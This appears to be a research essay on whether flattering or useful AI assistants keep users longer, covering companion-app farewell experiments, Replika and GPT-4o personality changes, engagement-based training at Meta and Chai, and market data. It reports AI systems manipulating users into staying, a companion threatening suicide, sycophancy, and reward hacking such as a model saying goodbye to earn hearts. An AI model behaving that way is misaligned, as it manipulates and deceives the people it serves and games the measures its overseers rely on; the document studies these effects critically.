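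Replies that discourage people from leaving keep them talking. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who received a plain farewell stayed for an average of 16 more seconds and sent an average of 0.23 messages. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Replies that expressed neediness or tried to restrain the user had smaller effects. Curiosity explained the response to the "one more thing" message, and irritation explained some of the response to the others, as people wrote back to object, but enjoyment didn't explain any of the effects. In a sample of people who kept writing, 75% repeated that they were leaving.

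Keeping someone in a conversation for an extra minute is weak evidence that they will return next month, and pressuring them to stay could drive them away. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these farewells from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to quit it, from 0 to 100. A neutral farewell scored 46. "I exist solely for you" scored 70, and a message in which the companion grabbed the user's arm scored 74. The "one more thing" message scored 43, which was not statistically different from the neutral one. A company that tested all of these would probably drop the needy messages and keep "one more thing", which held people longest without a detectable increase in how likely they said they were to quit. But the participants only imagined their reactions, and nobody tracked whether real users left.

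Interviews and chat logs give some idea of what happens in longer relationships. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, studied 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI, six of them with general assistants such as ChatGPT. Many described companions that ended every message with a question. One woman said that her AI boyfriend would block her after an argument, and that winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. Another tried to break up with a Character.AI companion, which replied that it would kill itself. She ended the relationship and said she was scared to try another.

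A second paper about the same people, *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), follows the relationships over time. Seven of the 16 had broken up with their companion, and five of those seven had gone back. Some had left because exams were over or a heartbreak had healed, and others because the conversations had become repetitive or the companion had lost its memory of them. Loneliness brought several back, in one case after about a year. One woman who could not stay away for more than a few days said, "It feels like taking drugs." These 16 volunteers are not enough to establish how common any of this is, but a single retention figure can mislead because a user who has left at three months may be back at twelve.

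### When the personality changes

Users become attached to a companion's particular personality, which the company can change overnight. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic role play for users worldwide. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered, "let's change the subject". De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that users mourned as if they had lost a partner. Active users the researchers surveyed had reported feeling closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

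General assistants can provoke the same reaction. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a later study by De Freitas and colleagues, who compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope". People who post on these forums are more devoted than most users, and De Freitas expects milder reactions from the average person.

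The protest over GPT-4o was partly grief, but many protesters wanted to keep a tool they knew. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign and found that some people had built their work around the model while others had bonded with it. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports that about 27% of the posts showed emotional attachment, and that being forced to switch did more to unite the protesters than attachment alone.

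*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on interviews, a survey and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, describes people who write instructions for ChatGPT to keep their companion's behaviour stable through updates. They have a reason to stay, since they would have to repeat that work elsewhere. But the effort also makes them sensitive to changes the company may want to make for good reasons. Once people are attached to a flattering model, replacing it with a franker one will lose the company more goodwill than releasing the franker one from the start would have.

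### Retention at a month and at a year

The trials suggest that a pleasing assistant should keep at least as many users as a more reserved one at one month. In one trial, people still found the relationship-seeking versions a little more engaging after twenty sessions and were sadder to stop using them. In the other, people felt better understood by the sycophantic assistant after three weeks than they had at the start. But neither trial measured ordinary retention, because the researchers paid people to keep coming back. Dropout was low in both trials and did not differ detectably between versions.

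Use over a year is much harder to predict. The novelty will probably have worn off for most users, and they will have few reasons to return to an assistant that offers little besides a pleasing manner. A smaller group will have become attached and may stay, or leave and come back, until an update spoils the assistant or their lives change. The assistant would then lose many users early but keep a loyal few. That would fit De Freitas and colleagues' description of companion apps, in which sessions last as long as those of games but long-run churn is high.

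A useful assistant should depend less on novelty, since people will still need help with next year's tax return after they get used to the assistant. An assistant that is both pleasing and useful may have the best prospects, because moderate warmth could keep people using it for the first few weeks and usefulness could bring them back afterwards.

These predictions extend well beyond the evidence, since neither trial lasted longer than four weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is unknown whether the effects they found would intensify or level off over months or years. A better test would randomly assign people free access to a warmer or cooler version of one assistant for a year, without paying them to use it, and count how many in each group still used it at the end.

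## How user feedback and product tests shape the models that are released

A company that updates its assistant every few weeks can't wait a year to learn whether users stay. It relies on signals it can record within hours or days, such as a thumbs-up, a further message or a return visit the next morning. These signals may favour a pleasing assistant even where a useful one would keep more users over the year. How strongly they favour it depends on which signal the company picks and how heavily it weights that signal in training.

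### From a heart to a changed model

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of this process at Meta. Users of its assistant, Meta AI, can press on a reply and choose a heart. They do so for about one reply in a thousand, often to end a conversation on a friendly note.

Han and colleagues assembled a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart from a user. They used these to train a reward model, a program that scores replies for preference training. The model estimated the probability that a user would give a reply a heart. They treated every reply without a heart as a negative example, even if someone had read and used it.

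They then trained the assistant. It wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made it more likely to produce answers like the highest-scoring one. Two other reward models, built on the judgements of expert annotators, scored helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They trained three versions of the assistant, giving hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Random groups of real users then tried the three versions, sending at least a million prompts to each.

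| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose most in role play, relationship support and companionship, and the replies became more cheerful. Because people often put a heart on a farewell, the version with the largest weight on hearts began saying goodbye for no reason, even in answer to gibberish. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. A less obvious bias was that the reward model marked down correct refusals, because users rarely put a heart on a refusal. Han and colleagues relied on the safety score to compensate.

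They had chosen hearts partly because hearts correlate with retention. When the share of first-day replies to which a new user gave a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. But the most heavily trained version gained only 28 hearts per 100,000 replies, or 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, that gain would raise the odds by only about 0.02%. This 28% increase in hearts may therefore bring almost no additional customers, while the helpfulness score falls by 16%.

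### Longer conversations and return visits

The companion app Chai had tried other signals two years earlier. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the test. Chai left the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot wrote four replies to every message, and a small reward model picked the one the user saw. One reward model predicted whether the user would keep writing, another whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and a third whether both would happen. Chai tested each reward model on a separate group of new users for thirty days. The gains below are relative to a group with no reward model.

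| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model designed only to lengthen conversations lengthened them most but improved retention least. Irvine and colleagues report conversations up to 70% longer in other tests and link these gains to the 30% gain in retention, but the group with that retention gain had conversations only 17% longer. In tests using ratings from one to four stars, predicting which replies would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 10%, while predicting which would get four had no clear effect. Avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding excellent ones.

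That is mildly encouraging for useful assistants, since someone who asks for a new reply is reporting a failure. However, Chai's chatbot was small and weak by later standards, and probably gave many nonsensical replies. A company whose model rarely gives such replies has less to gain from removing failures, and may have to make its model more charming instead.

*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar conflict between session length and return visits with Microsoft's earlier chatbot Zo. Users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions. This is only a correlation, and some people may have had one long talk out of curiosity. But the choice of training signal clearly affects whether an assistant prolongs conversations. Training on users' heart reactions led an assistant at Meta to end conversations, while Chai's first reward model selected replies that prolonged them.

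### Where the tests mislead

More recent work has run into the same problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a cycle of user feedback, training and A/B tests for social chatbots, which raised engagement over a series of releases. The twelfth version, however, lowered engagement in the live test, even though the reward model trained on users' data had rated it higher in more than 70% of comparisons. It had learned to score well on the reward model, and only the live test showed that this had not made it more engaging.

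One remedy is to predict more than one user reaction. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) trains on several behaviours over several time periods, so developers can see when a model improves on one and worsens on others. This method might have revealed the problem with Meta's farewells early if heart reactions had risen while further messages fell. It wouldn't expose flattery that improved every recorded behaviour.

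Live tests have their own weakness, because users change what they ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can raise its average score by encouraging more of the requests it handles well, without answering any request better. Suppose a friendlier version of an assistant leads people to chat about their day more often and ask for help with broken spreadsheets less often. These chats rarely fail, so approval rises even though the assistant is no better at spreadsheets.

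Discarding the first days of a test doesn't reliably solve this and can make the distortion larger. People may also need time to discover what a new model can do that the old one couldn't. A short test would then undercount improvements in usefulness. It would also overrate a warmer manner, which is obvious from the first reply but, as in Kirk and colleagues' trial, loses some of its appeal within weeks.

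### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a company basing a release on such signals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, a controversial move at a company that had cared mainly about research. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

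That month's update combined changes to memory, fresher data and better use of feedback. In its longer account of the episode, OpenAI says it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report the same diagnosis from inside the company, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

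Engineers had built many candidate versions, and those with the best scores for intelligence and safety went into A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH by hand and said that it felt off because it did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

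The accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite three employees who say that Model Behavior set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. By the employees' account, some staff had identified the problem and the company went ahead anyway, whereas OpenAI's account suggests that it missed the problem. Either way, OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The objectors therefore had only their judgement to set against favourable numbers.

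OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Its *Model Release Notes* mentioned "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One jokingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

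OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. But HH had done well on daily return as well as on ratings, so a measure that covers only another day or two might not have caught the problem. More concretely, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

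The public reaction doesn't show that most users disliked HH. The complaints came from the most vocal users, and OpenAI acted before anyone could tell whether ordinary users were leaving. People in the A/B test had liked HH, and the wider public may have too. OpenAI withdrew the update even though its own figures favoured it, after public embarrassment and in line with its written policy against sycophancy. A company with less reputation at stake might have kept it.

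The rollback still left users with a sycophantic assistant. It restored GG, a version from March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates, including GG, as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding, so users who wanted those improvements had to accept the sycophancy too.

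GG remained the default for months. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Some may not have been using GG, but their cases suggest that the measurements could miss serious harm. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every day because it confirms a delusion counts as a satisfied, returning user. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it had little data that could show such a user was in trouble.

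### Removal, return and retirement

After the protests against the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question". OpenAI's internal tests showed no increase in flattery, according to Fla's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 for warmer, more approachable chat responses*.

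OpenAI was under pressure from competitors as well as protesters. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The next month OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and described its most-used version as warmer.

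OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though business and education customers could use it in their custom chatbots until April. OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of the 800 million weekly users it reported in late 2025, the figure would be 800,000.

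Even the larger number is a small part of the market, but the percentage understates how many people wanted the old model. Most users couldn't choose it because they didn't pay for a subscription. If one user in twenty had one, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Subscribers also had to select GPT-4o over a newer and more capable default, and some who liked its manner may have settled for the newer models once OpenAI made those warmer. But some of those who stayed with GPT-4o used it for creative work and valued it as a tool. The 0.1% measures demand for one ageing model, so it can't show how many people want a pleasing assistant.

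The protesters' influence was much larger than their share of users. OpenAI says that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. The settings let users choose more warmth without imposing it on others, but a change to the default personality affects everyone. When one product serves everyone, a small group that cares intensely about tone can change it for all users if the majority doesn't care enough to object.

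OpenAI's later changes haven't all gone in the same direction. Its release notes record a more conversational default in January 2026 and a "more measured and grounded" tone in February. The next two changes suggest that OpenAI wasn't aiming only for longer conversations. In March it cut back phrases like "You'll never believe…", which resemble the "one more thing" farewells that kept people talking in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. In May a new default model dropped unnecessary follow-up questions in casual advice, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

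### What companies now supply

Two studies have looked for trends across many companies' models, and their results seem to conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their decision tasks to 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Each of the 30 tasks had two opening messages, one for each way a user might be leaning. Another model then counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each model's first reply.

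All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. A few of the earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the share of arguments supporting the user's leaning has changed by −0.24 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from no change. Ratings of flattery and agreement also showed no significant trend.

A chatbot's reply can favour the user's view and still inform them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment, the ordinary chatbot favoured people's initial leanings but also raised points they had overlooked. People with opposite leanings made decisions 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than those who decided alone. This effect almost disappeared with the more sycophantic chatbot.

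Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point.

Both results can be true because a model can become friendlier without changing its arguments. Suppose the woman with the houseplant business shows her plan to an older model, and its reply lists three reasons to go ahead and two risks. A newer model's reply lists the same reasons and risks, but adds a joke about killing ferns and says it is rooting for her. The newer reply would raise Kirk and colleagues' score but leave Conlon and Schwardmann's count unchanged.

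Differences in method could also widen the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann gave every model the same ChatGPT-like instructions, which may have hidden changes in the models' default personalities. Their questions about taxes and investments gave the models little chance to act like a friend. In about a quarter of cases, the grader could identify no arguments in the reply, and the researchers recorded a neutral 50%, which could obscure a trend. The periods studied overlap only partly. Kirk and colleagues' data include 2023, before Conlon and Schwardmann's flat period begins, and end before the changes of 2026.

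Neither trend describes what the average user receives, because every model counts equally, whether it has a few thousand users or hundreds of millions. Conlon and Schwardmann also accessed the models through APIs, the connections that software developers use, and such results can quickly become outdated. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested one API twice, two months apart, and found that the model's behaviour had completely reversed.

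It is still surprising that models have become friendlier without becoming more sycophantic, because friendliness and sycophancy rose together in experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues. Companies may be limiting sycophancy with tests like those OpenAI promised after withdrawing HH. Sycophancy may also have grown in long conversations about personal troubles, which Conlon and Schwardmann would have missed because they scored only first replies to decision problems.

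## What people use general assistants for and which ones they keep

How much a company gains from a friendlier assistant depends partly on what people use it for. Affection may be nearly all that someone seeking company wants, but it is of little use to someone who wants a paragraph translated. Most of what people type into ChatGPT is practical, though the usual ways of counting miss some of the emotional use.

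### What people ask for

The best-known breakdown of assistant use comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. To protect privacy, none of the researchers read the conversations. Software removed personal details, and language models sorted each message into one of 24 topics, using earlier messages as context.

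United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that three groups of topics made up 77% of ChatGPT messages: practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice (28.8%), seeking information (24.4%) and writing (23.9%). Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%, which is still about 48 million of the 2.5 billion daily messages, and games and role play made up 0.4%.

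Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total to more than 70%. Most personal requests are practical too, so this is not a shift towards pleasing assistants. OpenAI's instructions to the model that sorts messages include "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of one unrelated to work.

OpenAI now updates these figures under the name Signals. The latest edition, *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026. It covers free and paid individual accounts but not business accounts or the coding tool Codex, so it probably understates how much people use ChatGPT for work. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) quotes global figures from Signals. The table lists them beside figures from the original study and from OpenAI's summary of that study, *How people are using ChatGPT*.

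| Share of messages | 2025 study | Signals, as quoted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for information or advice | 49% | 42.1% |
| Asking for a task to be done | 40% | 39.8% |
| Expressing | 11% | 18.1% |
| Related to work | under 30% | 37.3% |

The expressive share has grown by more than half, to 18.1% of messages, but this may overstate demand for pleasing assistants because OpenAI counts any message that asks for neither information nor a task as expressing, including "thanks, that worked". Only 7.5% of messages in the newer figures had self-expression as their topic, and that group includes greetings and chitchat as well as relationships and role play. At least 10.6 of the 18.1 percentage points must therefore be remarks people made while discussing something else. The share of messages related to work also rose, so people seem to be using ChatGPT more for both expression and work.

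Users describe their habits in much the same way. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 American ChatGPT users how often they used it for productivity, social interaction, entertainment and novelty. For 84.4%, productivity was the most frequent use or tied for it. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in the conversations participants shared. Yet only a fifth said they had never used AI for social purposes.

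This sample excludes some of the people most relevant to this question. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, which ruled out casual users. They also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which ruled out anyone too attached to an assistant, for work or company, to accept that price.

### What the counts leave out

Suppose the woman with the houseplant business asks ChatGPT how long her savings will last, and adds that she cries in the car park before every shift. OpenAI's classifier picks one topic based on what the user wants the assistant to do, so it would probably label her message a practical request. But whether she comes back may depend on how ChatGPT responds to what she said about crying.

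For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected chat histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. These people often mentioned worries and frustrations while asking for something else. Over three years, the share of conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves rose from a few per cent to roughly a fifth or more in every country. It also rose among people who had used ChatGPT throughout, so new users can't explain the whole increase. The participants were mostly young people who do small paid jobs online, and they don't represent their countries, but the trend matches the one in OpenAI's global figures.

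Counting messages can also understate how much time people spend on personal matters. Ma and colleagues examined 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who used ChatGPT free in return for sharing their transcripts. Conversations about relationships averaged 2.96 turns, compared with 1.35 for translation. A message count includes those extra turns, but not the extra minutes someone may spend writing about a break-up or rereading the answer. If each message about relationships took three times as long as the average message on other topics, 1.9% of messages would become 5.5% of the time. That is a big correction, but it doesn't change the overall picture. Long conversations also aren't a reliable sign of emotional use, since the longest in this collection were about tutoring and health.

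WildChat also shows how unstable small collections can be. Self-expression was generally below 10% of the Australian conversations through most of 2024, then reached 60% in June 2025. Ma and colleagues interpret this as people broadening their use of ChatGPT, but a swing that large seems more likely to come from a change in who was using the free service.

Emotional use can be low on average but heavy among a minority. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reanalyses a survey of 467 British and American adults who chat with AI for social reasons. When asked about their companion, 74.9% named a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and 19.7% named a dedicated companion app. Respondents spent an average of about 5.5 hours a week with AI companions, though a few very heavy users probably raise that figure.

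A survey of volunteers can't establish market shares. But general assistants have so many users that they could supply most AI companionship even if it is a tiny part of their use. This evidence suggests that many people who want AI companionship already use an assistant that provides both help and company, so a companion app has to win them away from it.

Practical use can also affect people's social lives. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for one day or two weeks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. In their written comments, 7.7% described asking friends, family or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to AI. An assistant can evidently replace some human contact without flattering users or pretending to be a friend.

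### Users, minutes and sessions

ChatGPT is still by far the largest general assistant, but its lead varies by measure. The table combines estimates from three firms that sell app usage data. Sensor Tower supplied the first three rows, Apptopia the next two and Yipit the last.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, end of May 2026 | 1.1 billion | 662 million | 245 million |
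| Share of assistant users worldwide | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Minutes per user per month | about 215 | 100 | 120 |
| Share of US daily app users, April 2026 | 38.1% | about 25% | 13.1% |
| Churn, February 2026 | 25% | above 36% | 36% |
| Subscribers still paying after 12 months, late 2025 | 68% | 57% | – |

Sensor Tower (2026) estimates that ChatGPT's mobile app passed a billion monthly users in May 2026, sooner after launch than any previous app. In March 2026, ChatGPT's share of assistant users across app and web had fallen below half for the first time. The figures for the end of May come from *ChatGPT全球市占率首度跌破50%* (2026), published by the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

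ChatGPT lost share without losing users. Dividing each assistant's users by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion, which probably counts people once for each assistant they use. If so, someone who starts using Gemini and keeps using ChatGPT lowers ChatGPT's share. OpenAI's own counts rose throughout the year, from 900 million weekly users in late February (CTV News, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*) to 1.2 billion by 2 November (Sacra, an investment research site).

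Outside firms don't have access to the assistants' own records, so they generally observe a sample of phones and browsers and scale up the results. They also count different things. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate from Similarweb data that ChatGPT had about 81% of all visits and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, and that no rival reached 10%. This seems to contradict Sensor Tower's estimate.

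Much of the gap disappears after weighting users by time spent. ChatGPT has 55% of the combined users of the three assistants in the table, but 71% of their combined time (users multiplied by minutes). The rest may come from differences in the months, samples and competitors covered, or from people opening ChatGPT more often for shorter visits. The fall below 50% was therefore less alarming for a company that sells subscriptions or advertising than it sounded in the headlines.

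The firms also disagree about how fast Claude has grown. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (May 2026) reports that Claude's share of daily users in the United States rose almost ninefold between January and April, from 1.5% to 13.1%. Sensor Tower reports that it roughly tripled over a year, from 4.4% to nearly 14%. Apptopia counts only people who open the mobile app on a given day, while Sensor Tower includes the website, where Claude is strong. Apptopia therefore probably missed much of Claude's earlier audience, which would exaggerate Claude's growth.

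*State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), a summary of Sensor Tower's report, gives ChatGPT's average use as 215 minutes per user a month, or about seven minutes a day. Claude's average is about four minutes a day and Gemini's just over three. Someone who scrolls through social media for 90 minutes a day spends nearly thirteen times as long there as the average user spends on ChatGPT.

Seven minutes a day is about what one would expect of a tool that people open with a question and close when they have the answer. It fits poorly with the fear that general assistants already hold people's attention the way social feeds do. But the figure is an average over everyone who used ChatGPT during the month, including people who opened it once. People in the companionship survey spent nearly seven times as long each day with their AI companions.

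### Who stays

*State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) cites a Yipit estimate that half of ChatGPT's desktop users were still active in the twelfth month, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. ChatGPT's figure is much higher than its 25% monthly churn might suggest. If a quarter of its users left every month and nobody returned, only about 3% would remain after a year.

Apptopia's May figures help explain the difference. Half of the Americans who used AI apps only a little stopped using them each month, while almost none of the frequent users did. About a quarter of lapsed users came back each month. Most churn is therefore casual users leaving and returning. A lower churn rate may mean that an assistant has become more satisfying, or that fewer of its users are casual.

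Subscribers are a better test because they have to decide whether the assistant is worth its price. After 12 months, 68% of ChatGPT subscribers and 57% of Gemini subscribers were still paying. Moore and Moore work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, but they didn't produce these estimates. The subscriber data also cover a far longer period than the trials of pleasing chatbots did. However, nobody assigned these subscribers to an assistant at random, and people who pay for an assistant probably already find it valuable.

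OpenAI's video app Sora, by contrast, had more than 12 million downloads, and people liked it as a creative tool, but Moore and Moore cite an estimate that fewer than 8% of its users remained after 30 days. The best consumer apps keep more than 30%. Sora offered a feed of amusing clips rather than a companion, so it isn't evidence of how long people keep using a product out of affection. But it shows that OpenAI's brand and reach weren't enough to keep most people using the app after the novelty wore off.

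People who stay with ChatGPT appear to find more uses for it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The rise in messages is better evidence than the number of kinds of task tried, which is a running total and can never fall. We would expect users to send fewer messages over time if they came mainly for a personality they grew tired of.

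Zhao and colleagues' trial is another small test of whether people return to AI after a break. Two weeks after the trial ended, participants who had gone without AI for two weeks reported using it less than the control group did. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, neither the number of messages nor the time spent differed significantly between the groups. The break therefore did not clearly reduce use, although a sample that size could miss a modest decline.

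Most people also settle on one general assistant. For most of 2025, fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another large provider, and only 9% of consumers paid for more than one of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the coding tool Cursor. This makes a franker assistant harder to sell, even to the large minority who preferred one in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, because it would usually have to replace the assistant a person already has and so match it at everything else. The figures leave out companion apps, which people may be more willing to add because they serve a different purpose.

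### Why Gemini and Claude grew

People bring mostly practical requests, the leading assistants are general ones, and most subscribers stay for a year. Claude, which Huang describes as popular with professionals, grew fastest in 2026. These facts are consistent with usefulness winning but don't prove it, because an assistant can gain users for reasons unrelated to how useful or pleasing it is.

Gemini's growth owes a good deal to Google building it into Android and Search, where people come across it without looking for it. Apptopia found in its March brief that Gemini's share of daily users worldwide had risen from 9% to 25% in six months. Gemini's weaker retention of desktop users is what one would expect if Google's reach brings in many people who never specifically wanted it. Its paying users, who did choose it, stay almost as long as ChatGPT's.

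Distribution doesn't fully explain Gemini's growth, since Google had owned Android and Search for years before Gemini took off. Moore and Moore give much of the credit to Nano Banana, an image generator that brought in 10 million new users in its first week. People came for a picture they could keep or share, a use that fits neither a work tool nor a companion.

Claude had no such platform behind it, but within a few weeks Anthropic advertised heavily, the product improved, and, at the end of February, a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department became front-page news. Anthropic's US advertising spending was nearly thirteen times as high in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and its Super Bowl commercials raised Claude's daily users by 11%, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. In the dispute, Anthropic had declined a partnership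 with the department, and OpenAI made an agreement with it.

Some ChatGPT users left in protest. Claude reached first place in Apple's US app store on 28 February and had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. Removals of the ChatGPT app peaked at about 200% above average in the week of 9 March. Huang says many of these users appeared to switch to Claude.

Apptopia played down the politics because Claude had been climbing since late January. It credited the growth mainly to a better product and campaigns to get people to install the app. That is a reasonable account of February, but Apptopia wrote it too early to cover most of the growth. Its later figures show Claude's share of daily US users rising from 1.5% in January to nearly 4% in February and 13.1% in April. The protest peaked in February, and about four-fifths of the gain came after that month.

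The protest can't explain everything either. Claude's churn had already fallen from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February, before the dispute made headlines, which suggests that people were finding more reasons to stay. In May, two months after the surge, Sensor Tower still put Claude's share of the American market at nearly 14%. Many people probably came to Claude because of politics and advertising, then kept it because they found it good enough. The episode's main lesson for the contest between useful and pleasing assistants is that large numbers of people will switch within days if they care enough about the reason. So far, people haven't left an assistant in comparable numbers because it was too flattering.

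Even if Claude's growth were due entirely to its quality, it would be hard to tell what subscribers valued, since they might stay for its help with spreadsheets, its encouragement or both.

Changes in ChatGPT's manner offer a rough test of whether manner drives use. According to Graphite, ChatGPT's sessions were largely flat from July 2025 to June 2026, although OpenAI made it colder, then warmer again, and withdrew GPT-4o during that time. Competition and seasonal habits could have masked an effect, and people who wanted more warmth may have left while others arrived. But if people came to a general assistant mainly for its manner, changes that provoked so much protest should have had a clearer effect on sessions.

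Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, is a better case for pleasing features. In July 2025 xAI added animated companions with provocative personalities. Between August and February, the time each daily user spent in the app rose from under 14 minutes to nearly 22, churn fell by seven percentage points, and Grok's share of daily users in the United States grew from 12% to over 15%. xAI also added image and video generation in August, so the companions may account for only part of these gains. The growth didn't last. By April, Gemini and Claude were the only assistants Apptopia found to be growing consistently in 2026.

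## How large the market for companion apps is

Grok includes animated characters as an extra in a general assistant, while hundreds of smaller companies sell only companionship. If the market split between pleasing and useful assistants, their apps would be the pleasing ones. Revenue from companion apps seems to have at least doubled in a year, but it is still only a few per cent of what people spend on AI apps. The company behind the best-known companion app went bankrupt in October 2026.

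### From two famous apps to several hundred

Replika gives each user a single companion, while Character.AI lets users invent characters and share them. Character.AI's mobile app came out in May 2023. By early 2024 its website was among the top five in Andreessen Horowitz's ranking of generative AI sites. The highest-placed newcomers in that ranking included three uncensored companion services, JanitorAI, Spicychat and CrushOn.

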